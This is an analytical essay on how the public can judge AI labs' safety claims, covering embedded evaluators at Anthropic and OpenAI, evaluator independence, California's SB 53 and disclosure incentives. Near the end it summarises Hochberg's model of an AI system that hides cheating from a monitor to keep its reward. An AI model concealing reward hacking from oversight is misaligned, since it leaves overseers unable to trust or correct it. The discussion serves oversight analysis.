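A lab with the right to redact can still keep a great deal from the public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers, which is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one. Readers have to take METR's word for how the evidence supports its conclusions, but METR was free to tell them that. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

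OpenAI's restrictions on outside inspectors cover some of the evidence that release dates also miss. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce staff will examine at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about it. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This could matter for judging sincerity, because the real reason for a decision may exist only in people's memories. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential to the agreement. Apollo has already used that right. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed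 the pilot, which might prevent a definite finding.

Altman responded to Anthropic's pledge on September 12 by pledging employee-level access at OpenAI too (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Transluce says the access it has is not comparable to employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments, since nobody forced OpenAI to arrange them, but doesn't think they fulfil the pledge. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with broader access in early 2027, so it's too early to call the promise broken.

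The labs also choose their own inspectors. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to dismiss. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. METR's October review suggests that these ties don't prevent criticism, though a reviewer without them might have written a different one. The complaint about size is harder to answer, because six people can't closely follow the work of more than 5,000.

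An inspector who needs a lab's next contract has a reason to report favorably on that lab. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff. Goodfire's main audience, by contrast, is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work, which may well make OpenAI's models safer but gives the public little independent evidence.

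Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors, but Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority whenever it likes. Doing so would probably embarrass Anthropic somewhat, which may be enough to protect METR from dismissal over a mildly critical report, but not over one that threatened a very profitable model.

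### What the law can add

Laws can require labs to disclose some of what outsiders would otherwise have to infer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days of discovering them. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Labs can therefore no longer keep all of this information to themselves, though the public may not see the reports.

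SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not punish employees who work on the risk of critical incidents for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the authorities. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The protection might not cover an engineer on an unrelated product team or embedded evaluators, who work for another organisation. Because it is designed to expose danger rather than hypocrisy, an employee who knew that a "safety delay" was really caused by a chip shortage might have nothing to report under it, unless the company had made a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

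The White House accord of September 29 is voluntary, but it now has deadlines. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors could start work a month before they know what standards to judge the companies by.

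Compliance with a rule is weaker evidence of sincerity than the same act done voluntarily. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80% of sincere labs and 20% of insincere ones would hire an independent auditor without any pressure. If a lab starts with even odds of being sincere, hiring one raises the probability to 80%. If a rule raises the two figures to 98% and 95%, hiring one raises the probability only to about 51%. The accord isn't a law, but a company that had watched the government shut down Fable 5 in June would hesitate to snub the president. Hiring an auditor in late December will therefore be weak evidence of a company's values. Anthropic's pledge is better evidence because it came more than two weeks before the accord, though the company may have expected government action and was about to sell shares.

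The public may still prefer the rule, even though outsiders can no longer tell which labs would have hired an auditor without it. If the aim is to have every lab audited, it is much better for 95% of insincere labs to hire an auditor than for 20% to do so.

### Do penalties encourage concealment?

Punishing a lab for faults it discloses can make it disclose fewer of them. Hochberg studies a similar problem in training AI systems. In his model, a system loses its reward whenever a monitor catches it cheating. Concealed cheating becomes more attractive than open cheating when

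d_O − d_K > c

Here d_O is the probability that the monitor catches open cheating, d_K is the probability that it catches concealed cheating, and c is the cost of concealment as a share of the reward. A fine on top of the lost reward increases the advantage of concealment. Hochberg's model is about software, but a lab that discovers a fault faces much the same comparison.

Suppose a regulator fines a lab 10 for every fault it learns about, hiding a fault costs the lab 1, and the regulator discovers one in five hidden faults. Disclosing a fault costs the lab 10, while hiding it costs 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 on average. Raising the fine to 100 widens the gap, because disclosure then costs 100 and hiding 21. With the original fine, the regulator would have to discover more than 90% of hidden faults to make disclosure cheaper. But if it cut the fine to 2 for faults that labs reported themselves and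 kept it at 10 for the others, disclosure would cost 2 and hiding would still cost 3 on average. Hochberg likewise finds that a large enough reward for honest reports can remove the advantage of concealment.

SB 53 partly follows this approach. It allows fines of up to $1 million for failing to report a critical incident, but not for having one. A report could still lead to a fine if it showed that the lab had broken its own framework, and it could lead to lawsuits and bad publicity even if the lab hadn't. For companies worth over a trillion dollars, the lawsuits and publicity probably matter more than the fine. The reporting period also starts only when the lab discovers the incident, which gives a cynical lab a reason not to look very hard.

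Outsiders can discourage labs from looking for incidents, just as a badly designed fine can. Anthropic disclosed its fourth hacking incident and the failure of its first search, and critics could use both against it. If observers only count incidents, a lab that finds and reports four will look worse than one that reports none because it never searched. An inspector with access to the records can find out how many transcripts each lab checked and what it did with the results.
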